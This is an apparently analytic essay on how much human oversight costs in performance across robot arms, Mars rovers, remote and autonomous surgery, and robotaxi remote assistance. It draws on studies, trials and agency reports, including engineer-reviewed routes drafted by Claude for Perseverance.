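Accounts of the study usually give a more flattering figure for the paralysed man, which comes from a longer task with the copilot. He had to move all four blocks in a set order, and 93% of them ended up in the right place. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that this took him about six and a half minutes and that he could not complete the task without AI. But the failures without the copilot come from the single-block trials, where one wrong pick or placement ended the attempt. In the longer task he could correct mistakes. In the single-block trials, the copilot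 raised his success rate from zero to 31%.

The results also come only from participants whose signals the computer could read. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but it couldn't reliably decode their attempted leg movements, and the researchers did not continue with them. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls the work a preliminary proof of concept, noting that it involved a single patient and that the tasks were not modelled on daily life.

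The study also did not test an arm that was given the block and its destination in advance. Judging by the positions on the table, such an arm would need about 14 seconds of travel at the permitted top speed of 5 cm per second. The participants had up to 80 seconds, and the paralysed man still failed in 22 of 32 trials with the copilot's help. The copilot evidently did not recover most of the performance lost by steering through his brain signals.

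### Switching control when the network fails

A system can also switch control completely, which is the same formula with $\alpha$ set to either 0 or 1. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) did this with a robot arm that a remote operator could steer until the network failed. A program on the robot then gave control to a local AI model, which turned camera images and instructions into movements. The program monitored the network delay, variation in that delay, the share of lost commands, and visual signs of whether the task was progressing.

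The arm put oranges on a plate in a simulation and yellow ducks on a plate in the laboratory. The network switched between three quality levels every 8 seconds. The best had a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds and lost no commands, while the worst had a delay of 500 milliseconds and lost every command. The researchers ran ten trials of each method in each setting and averaged the times of the successful trials.

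| Who controlled the arm | Success, simulated | Time, simulated | Success, real | Time, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator throughout | 90% | 15.3 s | 100% | 28.3 s |
| Local model throughout | 60% | 33.4 s | 50% | 59.5 s |
| TEAR, switching between them | 90% | 45.2 s | 90% | 63.7 s |

Unlike most studies of shared control, this one also tested the machine working alone. The machine was slower and less reliable than the person, so keeping the operator in control did not reduce performance in these tasks. Switching control between the person and the local model raised the model's success rate by 30 to 40 percentage points but took longer than either working alone.

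TEAR did save the operator some time. The operator steered for only 19.8% of the time in the simulated trials and 27.4% in the real ones. That is about 9 of 45.2 seconds in simulation, compared with 15.3 seconds when the operator steered throughout, and about 17 seconds in the real trials, compared with 28. The operator's steering time per job therefore fell by roughly 40%, about half the reduction one might infer from the percentages alone.

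The program was not very reliable at switching control. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran it on recordings in which an expert had switched control seven times, and it predicted two of the switches. In the real trials, a supervisor made four of the switches by hand. The program also has better evidence for taking control from the operator than for giving it back. All three network measures had clearly worsened before an expert handed control to the local model, but none of the visual signs had changed significantly before an expert took it back. A program that learns from such examples may detect a bad connection quickly but be slow to detect that the model is failing, which is when the person is most needed.

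### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the person in the earlier example decides on the bottle and steers left at 6 cm per second, while the computer still predicts the cup and steers right at 6 cm per second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sideways commands cancel out. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the person would have to push left at more than 24 cm per second to move the gripper left. If the joystick's maximum is 10 cm per second, the person can't move it left once $\alpha$ passes 0.625. The gripper keeps moving right until the computer changes its prediction or somebody switches the assistance off.

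Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), measured how much time such errors waste. Eight students used their arm movements to steer a robot called HERB toward the farther of two objects. In half of the trials, the researchers had the computer aim at whichever object was closer to the hand, which at first was the wrong one. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than those with a right one.

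Strong assistance was 19.4 seconds slower than weak assistance over all the trials. When the prediction was right, it was no slower, and on hard tasks it was faster for every user. The extra time must therefore come from the trials with a wrong prediction, at roughly 40 seconds each. If, for illustration, strong assistance saved 10 seconds whenever the prediction was right, it would need to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth using, so a prediction with 80% confidence, like the one about the cup, would only break even.

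Wrong guesses also affected later trials, because users who had seen the robot make a mistake no longer trusted strong assistance and couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right this time. The UCLA copilot made similar errors. With an early version of its rule for the arm, it once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on its target, although the participant had steered to the right place.

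*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that blending a person's safe path with a machine's safe path can produce an unsafe one. If a wheelchair user steers to the left of a pillar and the computer steers to the right, the average of the two leads into the pillar.

A system can also count its own movements as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose it moves the arm towards the cup and then infers the goal from where the arm has gone. The cup now looks like a more likely goal, $\alpha$ rises, and the system moves the arm even more firmly towards it. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by inferring the goal only from the person's joystick input. Training on blended movements, as in *BlenDAgger*, could raise a similar problem, because each correction the robot learns from is partly its own output.

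### Faster, but less in control

People do not always like the assistance that makes them faster. Javdani and colleagues asked ten people with experience in robotics to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Each used the system that helps with all goals at once and a simpler one that predicts a single goal and blends its commands with the user's. They finished significantly sooner and moved the joysticks less with the first system. They could tell they were faster with it, but felt more in control with the simpler one.

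They also tended to prefer the simpler system. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the simpler system) to 7 (preferring the faster one), but with only ten people the preference was not statistically significant. One user who had become faster still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some who preferred the faster system let the arm do most of the task and made only small corrections, while those who preferred the simpler one often pushed against the assistance. Both systems assisted the user, so the study doesn't show how either compares with unaided steering.

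In the HERB experiment, every user preferred strong assistance on hard tasks when the prediction was right. On easy tasks users were divided, and some chose weak assistance even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa think differences in difficulty explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people want assistance at all. If so, people are quite willing to give up the feeling of control when steering is hard, but prefer to keep it when assistance would save only a second or two.

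Feeling in control also differs from deciding what happens. Javdani's users rated the two systems more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted than on whether they felt in control. For some of them, the arm seems to have reached the right object by a route they had not chosen. A person overseeing the arm may not mind if it chooses the route, but it would matter much more if it chose the object.

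The UCLA arm copilot let participants decide where the gripper went and took over only the grasp and the release. This raised the unimpaired participants' combined success rate from 31% to 79%, so a large part of the recoverable loss lay in the last few centimetres. Handing over more of the movement would not necessarily recover the rest, because a system that steers further from the target has less evidence about what the person wants. A ceiling on $\alpha$ low enough for the joystick to override the machine would let the person correct a wrong guess, but would somewhat slow hard tasks. The correction must also arrive while the arm is still moving, which rules out blending when radio signals take minutes to reach the robot.

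## Driving rovers on Mars

At Mars's average distance from Earth, about 225 million km, a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to arrive. An operator who steered a rover by video would see the result of each command 25 minutes after sending it. NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of 4.2 cm per second, so by then it could have rolled another 63 metres. Making one move and waiting to see the result before making the next, as Ferrell's operators did, would be safer but would allow only about ten moves in the roughly four hours that the rover can drive each day.

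Even ten moves would need a link that stayed open throughout the drive, but Perseverance generally has to stand still to communicate with Earth or with the orbiters that relay its data. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's rovers, therefore rules out direct control. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human planners have instead sent each rover a route to follow.

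### From one day's pictures to the next day's drive

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes how this worked in spring 2022, when JPL hurried Perseverance to an ancient river delta. At the end of a drive, the rover photographs the ground around its wheels and the terrain it will probably cross next, and sends these pictures before less urgent data. An analyst on Earth checks for faults, wheels off the ground and nearby hazards, then decides whether the rover may drive again.

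The planners sketch the next route on a three-dimensional model made from the pictures. They usually choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres. Beyond that, they set waypoints at most about 120 metres apart, mark areas the rover must avoid, and let the rover choose its path between waypoints. Software turns the sketch into commands, and other programs check them and estimate how long the drive will take. Once the commands reach Mars, the rover waits until late morning for its motors to warm up, drives until its time runs out or the Sun gets low enough to spoil its pictures, and reports back.

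Days on Earth and Mars do not line up, so on some Martian days, called sols, the rover's report arrives too late for the planners' shift. If they wait for it, the rover can drive only every other sol. In April 2022 the planners tried extending the previous route without knowing how far along it the rover had got, and Perseverance covered 699.9 metres in three sols. Rankin and colleagues estimate that this method makes such periods almost twice as efficient, which implies that waiting for each report would have reduced the driving by nearly half.

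The rover can't keep driving like this indefinitely, because its estimate of its own position gets worse as it drives. On one sol of the 2022 campaign, it had to pass between two craters whose rims the planners had marked as forbidden. It had gone 470 metres without a correction from Earth and could no longer find a path that was certain to miss both, so it stopped 14 metres into that day's drive. The planners worked out its position from new pictures and sent it on. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that in February 2026 the rover worked out its own position by matching its pictures to an orbital map, which should make such stops rarer.

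### What the rover works out for itself

A program called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav, steers the rover between waypoints. Two cameras photograph the same ground from slightly different positions, and the rover uses the differences between the pictures to build a map of terrain height. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead. It ranks possible paths, then tests the best ones for safety.

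*Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes the safety test. The program estimates the lowest and highest positions each wheel could take on the ground, and rates the path by the worst combination. If a wheel might land on a rock or just beside it, the rover has to be safe either way. The test takes a lot of computing, so the program runs it on the highest-ranked paths first. If they all fail, it has to test the rest of the list, which is slow.

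ENav assesses only the shape of the ground, so it can rate soft sand as safe as bedrock. Planners therefore have to mark suspected sand traps. The older rover Spirit drove into one in 2009 and never got out. Planners also misjudge sand. They expected Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater to be easy, but the wheels slipped so badly that several drives ended in faults.

Earlier rovers had similar software but much slower computers. Spirit, its twin Opportunity, and Curiosity, which landed in 2012, paused for about two minutes to process the pictures for each step. Autonomous driving could be four to ten times slower than following a path sent from Earth, so planners mostly used it to add tens of metres at the end of a drive. Perseverance has a second computer with a special image-processing chip, and usually analyses the ground while moving. Its motors now limit its speed more than its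 computers do.

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest distance any rover had covered in one sol. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the duration as about 4 hours and 24 minutes. The rover chose its own path for 403 of those metres. People made the long drive possible by starting it as soon as the motors were warm and using the tilt of the ground to calculate how late the rover could continue before the Sun entered its cameras' view.

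### How much of the lead is due to autonomy

Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance on 28 May 2025, when both had driven just under 37 km. Perseverance was on sol 1,519 and Curiosity on sol 4,554, so they had averaged 24 and 8 metres per sol. *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share at about 6.2% of Curiosity's distance and 90% of Perseverance's. The older rovers show that autonomy does not explain the whole threefold difference in distance per sol.

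| Rover | Share of distance driven autonomously | Fewest sols needed to drive 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit | About 5% | 594 |
| Opportunity | About 5% | 96 |
| Curiosity | About 6% | 240 |
| Perseverance | About 90% | 31 |

The shares for Spirit and Opportunity come from JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), and the sols come from Rankin and colleagues. Opportunity covered its fastest 5 km in less than half the time Curiosity needed, even though it had a slower computer and used about as little autonomy. Terrain, rover condition and mission priorities must account for much of that difference.

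Maimone and colleagues credit Perseverance's lead partly to its faster computing, which made so much autonomous driving possible, and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. Wheel damage also handicapped Curiosity. An engineer named Trosper explains in JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* that small, sharp rocks began to puncture Curiosity's wheels early in the mission, and that its navigation software did not avoid them. Perseverance has sturdier wheels and more clearance under its body.

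Changing the mission plan alone can greatly increase a rover's pace. Perseverance took 13 months to drive its first 4.9 km, while its team checked its systems and studied the rocks near the landing site. In the 2022 campaign, it drove another 5.1 km in 31 sols. Its average distance per sol rose more than tenfold, with the same computers and only slightly different software. The team had cut back science and cancelled many midday communication sessions. It had also chosen a 4.8 km route over a 2.4 km one, because the short route crossed rocks and sand where the rover would often have driven less than 50 metres a day autonomously. Planners still could not have filled the extra driving time without autonomy.

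JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* estimates that the rover crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed. This comparison holds the terrain constant, but the rovers also differ in their computers and wheels. The fairest test would be to send Perseverance over the same ground with ENav switched on and off, which JPL has not done.

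The best available evidence is Perseverance's own driving record, which Maimone and colleagues break down by driving mode for the first 42 km. The rover chose its own way around obstacles for 75% of that distance and followed the planners' path for 23%. The usual figure of 90% seems to have a broader meaning. IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* quotes a paper on ENav in which 90% is the share of the distance where the software evaluated the terrain. That share probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but kept to the planners' path.

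Perseverance averaged 93 metres per hour when driving autonomously and 82 on paths drawn by human planners, so planners slowed it only a little while it was moving. They limited its daily distance more, because they can only draw a detailed path over ground they can see well. The longest stretch it has driven on a planned path in one sol is 93 metres, compared with 403 on its own and a typical 200 to 250 in the 2022 campaign. If people had to choose every metre, the rover would probably cover less than half as much ground on a day devoted to driving. This may overstate the loss somewhat, since planners tend to take over on difficult ground. Over the whole mission the loss would be smaller still, because the rover spends many sols drilling and examining rocks.

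### Letting the rover keep its own timetable

Planners used to set the time of each of the rover's activities as well as its route. They couldn't know exactly how long a drive or measurement would take, so they had to allow extra time. If they reserved three hours for a drive that took two and a half, the rover could sit idle for half an hour.

*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a program called On Board Planner, which has adjusted the timetable on the rover itself since October 2023. Scientists and engineers still request the activities. The change raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026). This means that with fixed timetables, the rover had been doing roughly a tenth less than it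 could. This comparison is closer than the one with Curiosity because the rover was the same before and after.

### Two routes written by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had chosen on Earth. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. ENav still steered the rover between the waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables, to check where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet.

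The engineers made only minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's announcement says the AI created a route without input from human route planners. That is a fair description of the draft, but people corrected the plan before it went to Mars.

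JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. The estimate appears in Anthropic's account but not in JPL's announcement, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting a large saving. It is a forecast, and neither account gives the hours spent on planning and review for these two drives.

Both distances were ordinary for Perseverance, which had averaged about 211 metres per drive in the 2022 campaign. The saving would be in people's time, which has become scarce. Maimone and colleagues report that during the period they cover, 25 people left the team that drives the rover and operates its arm and drill, and that JPL could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

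Faster planning could even give people more control. Rankin and colleagues found that a shorter planning day let the team review and respond to results more often. It is unclear whether JPL would use the time saved for that or for planning longer drives with fewer people. The correction in the sandy corridor suggests that the engineers examined Claude's route carefully, but they may become less careful if they review hundreds of routes and find almost nothing wrong.

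### Autonomy without a rival

No rival forced JPL to let its rovers steer themselves. China's Zhurong rover landed in May 2021, but it explored a different region and drove only about 451 metres in its first 60 sols. JPL was trying to get more science out of a limited number of sols, and the delay meant that a rover steered by humans got less done in each one. The competition argument says that people give up control because rivals would otherwise overtake them, but a large loss of performance from oversight can evidently push people towards autonomy without any competition.

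JPL gave up less control than readers might infer from the 90% figure. Even when planners drew every metre of the path, nobody on Earth could stop a drive in time, so letting the rover steer removed no usable veto. People still decide where the rover goes, which areas it must avoid and whether it may drive at all. In 2022, for example, after a software fault restarted the rover's computer in the middle of a drive, the analyst refused permission to continue until the team had restored the lost data. On days when the pictures arrive in time, the rover loses almost no driving to this review, because the planners can work while it is parked.

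JPL has also been slow to give the rover more freedom, presumably because nobody can go to Mars to free it if it gets stuck. ENav's original settings barred the rover from slopes steeper than 16 degrees. A team began relaxing the limits, using simulations to check the effect, only when steep or rocky ground made autonomous driving impossible for two months in spring 2024. When new driving software went into use in August 2025, JPL kept some features switched off because engineers had not finished testing them.

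A more ambitious mission could leave people with less to do. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) discusses Endurance, a proposed Moon rover that would drive 2,000 km in about four years. The report concludes that human control would be too slow because relay satellites would seldom be available. The signal delay alone would not rule out steering from Earth, since a signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second. Endurance would have to drive day and night at about 1 km per hour, with people checking on it less often than they check on the Mars rovers.

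## Surgery by remote control

Surgeons sit close enough to their robots to steer every movement as it happens, which nobody can do with a Mars rover. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that da Vinci robots, made by the American company Intuitive, were used in about 3.15 million operations in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots as Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy.

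### From the hand to the instrument

The surgeon sits at a console, watches magnified video from a camera inside the patient and moves two hand controllers. The console measures the position of each hand many times a second and sends it to the robot, whose computer works out how to move the tip of the instrument to the matching position. The surgeon sees the result on the video and uses it to correct the next movement. The console and the robot are usually in the same room, but in telesurgery a long-distance network connects them.

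The computer also makes the surgeon's hands more precise. With motion scaling of 3 to 1, a hand movement of 3 cm moves the instrument 1 cm, and a tremor of 0.3 mm shrinks to 0.1 mm. Because the hand has to move farther, it runs out of room sooner. The surgeon then presses a clutch to disconnect the instrument, moves the hand back and reconnects, as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a veterinarian using such a console to operate on the gallbladder of a live pig. The recording contains 46 usable clutch releases in about 28 minutes, or about one every 37 seconds.

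A filter removes more of the tremor. Hands tremble roughly ten times a second, much faster than a surgeon deliberately moves. If the computer averages the hand's position over the last tenth of a second, a tremor of exactly that frequency cancels out, but the instrument lags the hand by about 50 milliseconds. Real filters are more refined, but they also reduce tremor at the expense of more lag. With both scaling and filtering, the surgeon still decides where to cut, and the instrument stops when the surgeon's hand does.

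### From New York to Strasbourg

On 7 September 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, working in New York, removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, about 6,200 km away. The delay between a hand movement and its appearance on the screen was about 155 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre takes roughly 60 milliseconds to make the round trip, so more than half of the delay came from the equipment and the route.

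Few hospitals followed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, suggest that limited robots and unstable networks held the field back for the next 20 years. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a review, also cites cost and regulatory, ethical and logistical problems.

### Remote and local surgery compared

Wang and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of telesurgery, at five Chinese hospitals between December 2023 and June 2024. They assigned either a remote or a local surgeon to each of 72 patients who needed a cancerous prostate or a kidney tumour removed. All the surgeons used the same model of robot, and each surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km from their patients and operated over dedicated lines with average round-trip delays of 20 to 48 milliseconds.

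An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, and needed neither a change of method nor a postponement because of a fault. A remote operation that a local surgeon had to take over would have been a failure. Nine patients withdrew, and the others had these results:

| Outcome | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
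| Successful operations | 32 of 32 | 30 of 31 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 mL | 50 mL |
| Median hospital stay after surgery | 6 days | 5.5 days |
| Patients with a serious complication | 1 | 0 |
| Surgeon's median workload score | 29 | 48 |

The one failure happened before the operation began, when equipment crushed a cable and the team had to postpone. Only one serious complication occurred, a heart attack that the researchers did not attribute directly to the surgery. The median remote operation took 16.5 minutes (12%) longer, but times varied so much between patients that this difference could easily be chance. The paper also reports differences adjusted for the individual surgeon, but some of them lie outside their own confidence intervals, so the unadjusted medians are a safer guide.

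The remote surgeons' lower workload ratings are hard to explain, since they did the same job over a longer link. They knew which group they were in, and Wang and colleagues suspect this influenced their ratings. The surgical teams also judged success themselves, though by fixed criteria. At least one author is affiliated with the robot's manufacturer.

The trial had too few patients to rule out a modest rise in risk, though it can rule out a large one. No failures in 32 operations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery, which is a generous allowance for an operation that usually succeeds.

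The network delays are far below the 200 to 300 milliseconds at which many users of a surgical robot begin to pause between movements, but they exclude the delay added by the robot and the video. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, a review of earlier work, lists six operations with the same model of robot over 3,000 km, at a total delay of 171 milliseconds. In 29 kidney operations with another robot, the total was 176 milliseconds over only about 190 km. Most of the delay evidently comes from the equipment, so better cameras and software could shorten it more than a better network could.

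Over long enough distances, network delay does affect how surgeons work. On the longest route in the trial, the network added about 17 milliseconds for every 1,000 km. At that rate, a link to the opposite side of the world would add about 340 milliseconds, enough to make many surgeons pause after each movement to see its result.

The trial measured how distance affected performance, which is only part of the performance cost of oversight, because a person steered the robot in both groups. It also left out the time of the local surgeon who stood by during each remote operation, ready to take over from a second console in the operating room. This precaution is reasonable, since in the pig operation the signals reporting the robot's state stalled for 3.7 minutes, until somebody restarted the software. But a hospital that must keep a surgeon ready for every remote operation gains a specialist's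 skill without saving any surgeon's time.

### Guiding a wire over a bad network

Chinese hospitals reserved good connections for their trial, while *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* examines worse ones. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students made 480 attempts to steer a wire through a plastic model of the arteries leading to the head, over 15 emulated networks.

On a good regional link, they reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts. On a simulated satellite link, with a 250-millisecond delay each way, less bandwidth and more lost data, they reached it in 25 of 32. The average time rose from 63.5 to 94.3 seconds, counting each failure as the full 150 seconds allowed, and errors per attempt more than tripled. The increase in time was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although attempts took significantly longer on the satellite link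 than on two intermediate links.

Delay alone did much less harm. With a delay of 300 milliseconds each way on an otherwise good link, operators again succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. This task probably tolerates delay better than cutting or stitching does, because a wire in an artery stays roughly where it is when the operator pauses, and the vessel walls help guide it.

A smaller test on a second robot was more reassuring, but it is weak evidence. Three operators reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a fault in the robot caused the one failure. Median times ranged from 92 to 126 seconds across six conditions. The slowest condition was local control with no network delay, probably because every operator did it first and got faster with practice.

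Success rates also don't show how close an operator came to failing. When the network lost 5% of the data, operators succeeded in 28 of 32 attempts, but all eight clinicians called the connection unacceptable. Entering the wrong branch of a plastic artery wastes a few seconds, but in a patient it could cause an injury. If clinicians refuse to operate over such a connection, it can't be used for surgery, even if most test attempts succeed.

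For some patients, a remote operation that takes half a minute longer would still be much better than a long ambulance transfer. In the United Kingdom, about 15% of stroke patients are suitable for having the clot pulled out through an artery, but only 4.4% receive the treatment, partly because few hospitals have the specialists.

### Robots that operate by themselves

The best-known attempt at autonomous surgery is *SRT-H* (2025), in which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Stanford automated the middle part of a gallbladder removal. A da Vinci robot placed three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct of gallbladders taken from dead pigs, and cut the artery and the duct between the clips.

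Two neural networks controlled the robot. Every three seconds, the first used recent pictures to choose the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If something had gone wrong, it chose a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network turned the words and pictures into about two seconds of movement. The team trained both on roughly 18,000 demonstrations, some of which began with a deliberate mistake so that the robot could learn to recover.

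Recovering from errors matters because the operation has 17 tasks in a row. If the robot completed each one 99% of the time and could not correct an error, it would finish only 84% of operations. SRT-H finished all eight without human correction, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would. It corrected its own errors, for example when the clip applier reached for both tubes at once or missed its target. Eight successes are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

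The robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though it moved its instruments less and more smoothly, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment. For this comparison, the team altered the tools to go through the motions without cutting, so that the surgeon and robot could work on the same tissue. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot "quite slow" so that people could intervene. Part of the 41% is therefore due to oversight, and a robot that nobody had to watch might have matched the surgeon's speed. The comparison included only one surgeon, so it is hard to say more.

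Robots still need more help when operating on live animals, which bleed and breathe. Yee and colleagues trained a robot on 849 demonstrations by a surgeon using ordinary hand-held instruments on four live rabbits. The robot then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits. The surgeon had to tell it when to move from one phase to the next, because the software meant to recognise the phase from video failed with the camera used in the operation. The robot could switch on the electric current for cutting only after five checks, including a safety switch controlled by the operator.

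Other results are more modest. GR00T-H, an open model trained on data from several kinds of surgical robot, completed a stitching test from start to finish in 25% of trials, and the other models tested never did. Earlier robots had matched or beaten experts at stitching pieces of bowel together neatly and consistently, but a sceptic quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* objected that surgeons often use a stapler, which takes seconds.

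### Why surgeons keep the controls

Surgeons still control surgical robots mostly because autonomous systems are immature. Robots have matched experts at single tasks such as joining bowel, but SRT-H was slower than a surgeon at a longer job, and the robot that operated on live rabbits needed a surgeon to guide it from phase to phase. A hospital that removed the surgeon now would probably perform worse.

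Surgeons lose little by controlling robots directly, which explains why there is so little hurry to automate surgery. With a 25-minute delay, JPL had to automate its rovers' steering or accept much shorter drives. A remote surgeon with a good connection loses perhaps a few minutes in a two-and-a-half-hour operation, and a surgeon in the same room as the patient loses nothing to distance. Companies can also compete by making direct control better. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive had just obtained European clearance for force feedback on its newest robot, which lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments press.

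Device approval will probably matter more later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved a camera that follows the operation by itself, according to Krieger, so it does not require surgeons to control every moving part. Krieger plans to test SRT-H on live pigs and then on people before seeking approval for the operation. The rules for more ambitious robots are unsettled. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a draft published in September, and FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a December workshop on how to weigh the benefits and risks of both autonomous and remotely operated robots. Approval may therefore delay telesurgery as well, so it does not explain well why surgeons steer robots rather than supervise them.

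Liability is also unsettled, even where a surgeon makes every movement. The agenda of the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) lists it among the questions regulators foresee for telesurgery across borders. A surgeon who steers each cut is an obvious person to hold responsible, but if a robot cut the wrong duct by itself, the supervising surgeon and the manufacturer could each blame the other. This may well make manufacturers cautious, but uncertainty about liability can keep a robot out of hospitals only once the robot is otherwise ready.

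There is the least evidence about what patients want. Wang and colleagues attribute the nine withdrawals from their trial to low confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery, and most of those patients chose a da Vinci robot instead. Five of the nine were due to have local surgery, so distance can't have been the only worry. None of them had to decide whether to let a robot operate by itself.

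Even with a better robot, an operation might still need a surgeon. Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years and wants robots to take over parts of operations, but "always" with a surgeon supervising. The surgeon may then tire less, but still spends the whole operation in the room. A hospital would save surgeons' hours only if one surgeon could supervise several operations at once. Each robot would then have to work safely alone while the surgeon dealt with an emergency at another table, and a patient with a torn artery may not be able to wait that long.

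## Robotaxis and their remote helpers

When a robotaxi's software cannot handle a situation, the car can usually stop and wait for help, so one person can look after many cars. In February 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Each ride therefore used less than two minutes of helper time, including idle time, whereas a taxi driver is busy for the whole ride. Keeping people involved takes very little labour on an ordinary day, but far more when many cars need help at once.

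### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person in an office watches video from the car and operates its steering, brakes and accelerator. This is direct control, so each moving car needs its own driver, and the delay in sending video and commands limits how fast it can safely go. If the round trip takes half a second, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres before a command to brake can take effect, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

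In remote assistance, the car drives itself and sends a question to a human helper when a situation is ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that comes to an unusual road closure. The helper offers information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if its software finds a safe way to do so. Waymo has published a video of a car holding back from a helper's suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

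Remote help resembles approval, except that the car's software determines when to send a request and can reject the answer. Waymo's helpers do not watch the cars between requests, so they can't catch a mistake when the software's confidence is too high to trigger one.

The German company Vay sells remote driving as a service. Its remote drivers bring empty rental cars to customers in Las Vegas. The customers drive the cars themselves, and the remote drivers take over again when they finish. Tesla mostly uses remote assistance, but keeps remote driving as a last resort so that it can move a stranded car without waiting for somebody to reach it. According to Tesla's reply to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026, helpers usually give advice or short commands, such as a nudge forwards or backwards. They may take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and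 drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres during a half-second signal round trip.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the companies draw too sharp a line between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a single input can make someone a driver, even if that person has no accelerator. Robotaxis are at Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means they must handle all the driving within their permitted area and stop safely without a person's help. Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may in effect drop to Level 2, where a person has to supervise, for the tens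 of seconds when it is asking for help.

### What seven companies disclosed

Markey's staff summarised the companies' answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What helpers can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
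| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 ms |
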